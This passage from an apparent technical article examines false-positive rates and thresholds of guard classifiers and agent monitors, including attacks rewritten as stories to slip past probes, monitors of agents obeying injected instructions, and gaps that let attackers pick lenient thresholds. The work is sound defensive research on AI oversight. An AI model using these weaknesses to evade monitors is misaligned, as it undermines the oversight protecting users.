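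The FPR of a guard model that reads text can also change with the length of the input and with the documents added to it. *LongGuard* (2026) notes that developers train guard models mostly on short texts, and proposes splitting long inputs into chunks so that a harmful passage makes up more of the text the model processes at once. Each additional chunk is another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold may have to rise with the number of chunks. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added harmless Wikipedia articles to prompts, as a search tool might. This made guard models more likely to answer "safe", which reduced false positives on harmless questions but also made the models miss more harmful content. An operator who saw only the lower FPR could mistake this for an improvement.

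### Attackers who adapt

If only the attacks change, the FPR stays the same and the TPR falls. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as stories. At an unchanged threshold, their selected probe missed 8.6% of the plain requests and 42.5% of the rewritten ones. A more complicated method that refined each attack using feedback wasn't significantly better than a single rewrite. The same probe missed only 2.4% of requests wrapped in published jailbreaks, so a test limited to known attacks would have greatly underestimated its miss rate on the rewritten requests.

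The flag rate can't reveal this kind of change, so the developer needs testers who keep looking for new attacks against the current classifier.

AUC can also drop sharply on unfamiliar data, but many test sets contain none. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. With ordinary cross-validation, where training and test items come from the same datasets, a probe had an AUC of 0.996. When each dataset was instead tested with a probe trained on the other 17, the AUC was 0.912. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe could do well in cross-validation partly by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. By the earlier bound, an AUC of 0.996 guarantees a TPR of at least 60% at an FPR of 1%, but with an AUC of 0.912 the TPR could be zero at any FPR below 8.8%.

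### One source with most of the false alarms

The false-positive rate can change even if the scores within each kind of traffic stay the same. In a hypothetical service, 1% of benign exchanges are about computer security.

| | Everyday exchanges | Security exchanges | All benign exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benign traffic | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| AUC against the same attacks | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
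| FPR | 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |

The pooled AUC of 0.998 looks excellent and the overall FPR meets a limit of 0.1%, but about nine in ten false alarms are on security exchanges. If security exchanges grow to 3% of traffic, perhaps because the company launches a coding product, the FPR rises to 0.28%, while the pooled AUC falls only to 0.996.

False positives also cluster in real data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors of AI-written text with thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on benchmark texts. The detectors had higher FPRs on web pages, and the false positives were concentrated on particular websites, apparently because the detectors reacted to page templates.

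### Certified thresholds for agent monitors

A developer can choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on its FPR. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) did this for monitors of language models, including agents that use software tools, and then checked the FPRs on test data.

Gao scored m benign cases that were not used in training and set the threshold at the r-th highest score. If the cases are independent draws from the same distribution as later traffic, the true FPR at that threshold is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the 95th percentile of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Gao used the largest r that kept this limit within the FPR budget. With 100 cases and a budget of 10%, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. Without the guarantee, it could be low enough for ten of the cases to exceed it. A budget of 5% requires at least 59 cases and, by the same formula,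 a budget of 0.1% requires at least 2,995. One of the four test settings had only 23 cases, so Gao set no threshold for it.

The table shows the other three, for monitors that combine activations with information from the text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | FPR and TPR, 5% budget | FPR and TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
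| The agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |

The first two monitors stayed within both budgets but missed between a fifth and a third of positives, despite their high AUCs. Some of the refusal test requests had also appeared in training, but the combined monitor stayed within budget on 762 unseen requests too, with FPRs of 2.1% and 7.2%. A monitor that used only the text had an FPR of 10.5% at the 10% budget, which works out to 41 false alarms among 389 benign requests. That is two more than the budget allows, a difference that could easily be chance.

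Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result on injected instructions, where a monitor that used only activations raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases, an FPR of 18.7%. Gao calculates that this many or more would occur only 0.17% of the time if the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The two sets contained different user tasks. The text-only monitor's FPR also varied by type of task. At the 5% budget, it was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, which produced both of its false alarms.

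Another monitor for the same task had an AUC of 0.922 when scored on single attempts. Gao's thresholds applied to cases of up to ten attempts each, and at the 5% budget this monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The 5% and 10% budgets are 50 and 100 times higher than an FPR of 0.1%, so even the successful results are weak evidence of how a classifier that blocks users' requests would perform.

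### From WildChat to production traffic

Cunningham and colleagues' comparison is a rare test at a much lower rate. With thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the rebuilt first-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic, the single exchange classifier 0.038% and the two-stage cascade 0.036%.

All three refused less production traffic than their WildChat setting would suggest, by a factor of up to 2.8. The comparison is rough because production users ask different things from WildChat users and the figures are flag rates, not FPRs. In the cascade, the 0.1% applied only to the second stage, and the first stage can only lower that rate because both stages must flag an exchange. The single exchange classifier therefore gives the most direct comparison, and it refused 62% less than expected.

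An FPR below the limit is also a problem, because the stricter threshold lowers the TPR. If an operator would accept an FPR of 0.1% in production but the threshold gives 0.038%, the TPR falls from 58% to 47% in the normal model with an AUC of 0.99.

### Setting and maintaining the threshold

After a model update, the developer can run stored benign prompts through the new model and count how many exceed the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests across many layers of the models, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89% of the others. A check based on AUC identified 2% of the cases with such a change. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts then brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target, but didn't always restore detection. In the Mistral example, the TPR was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. For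 an FPR of 0.1%, 1,000 prompts would be too few, and stored prompts also become outdated as users' interests change.

A developer can set the threshold to flag a fixed share of recent unlabeled traffic, which is more current than the test data, but the resulting FPR and TPR depend on how common attacks are. Shire and Kim simulated a rise in harmful prompts from 1% to 5% of traffic between the old and new samples. Keeping the flagged share constant cut the FPR to less than a third of its target and the TPR to between 21% and 32%. Adjusting the threshold automatically this way would make a classifier most lenient during a wave of attacks. It would also keep the flag rate constant, so the operator would lose a useful warning sign. It seems safer to keep the threshold fixed, investigate any change in the flag rate, and reset the threshold only after someone has read the highest-scoring exchanges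 and removed the attacks.

Shadow deployment, which Anthropic used for its final system, measures the flag rate on real traffic before any user gets a wrong refusal. Reviewers still have to read the flagged exchanges to find out how many were harmless. Attackers also have no reason to work around a classifier that doesn't block anything, so shadow deployment can't show how well the classifier will hold up once it starts blocking.

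Gao's method adds a margin that protects against an unlucky calibration sample but not against changes in traffic. With 10,000 benign exchanges and a limit of 0.1%, it would set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which gives an FPR of about 0.05% on average. In the normal model, this margin lowers the TPR from 58% to 50%. The guarantee applies only to the FPR over all traffic combined, so one source can still have a very high FPR.

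Separate thresholds for each source can correct this. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) studied a text classifier for African languages whose output was supposed to include the correct label 90% of the time. With a single threshold, the output included the correct label for 90.2% of news articles overall, but for 77.5% of those in Somali and 96.4% of those in Nigerian Pidgin. With a threshold for each language, the figure was at least 88% in every language, but the system passed 10.1% of news articles to a human, up from 6.6%.

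A blocking classifier with a separate threshold for each source would need a benign sample of at least 2,995 items from each one to get Gao's guarantee at an FPR of 0.1%. Attackers could also disguise their requests as coming from the source with the most lenient threshold. And the same FPR for every source may not be desirable. In the earlier example, cutting the FPR on security exchanges from 9% to 0.1% would require a much higher threshold, which would probably let many cyberattack requests through. Sending flagged security exchanges to a second check instead of refusing them could be a better compromise.

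### What low-FPR training leaves unsolved

Like AUC, partial AUC and positives at the top depend only on the order of the scores, so raising every score by 0.5 doesn't change them. It also doesn't change TPR at an FPR of 0.1% if the developer recalculates it on new data, because the calculation picks a new threshold. To detect drift, the developer has to measure the FPR at the threshold in use.

These losses can improve the order of the highest-scoring benign items in the training set, but they can't correct for kinds of benign traffic missing from that set. Gao tried a partial-AUC loss covering FPRs up to 10% on the refusal task. AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while the TPR at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell. A separate attempt for the 5% budget lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, so the improvement is only weak evidence.

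*DACTYL* (2025), a study of AI-text detection, found that a threshold can transfer badly even when a classifier scores well on two-way partial AUC, which focuses on low FPRs. The classifier with the highest score on essays had an FPR above 90% on another dataset at the same threshold. That classifier was trained with cross-entropy. One trained with a ranking-based loss didn't fail this way, but it was built on a different language model, so the loss may not explain the difference.
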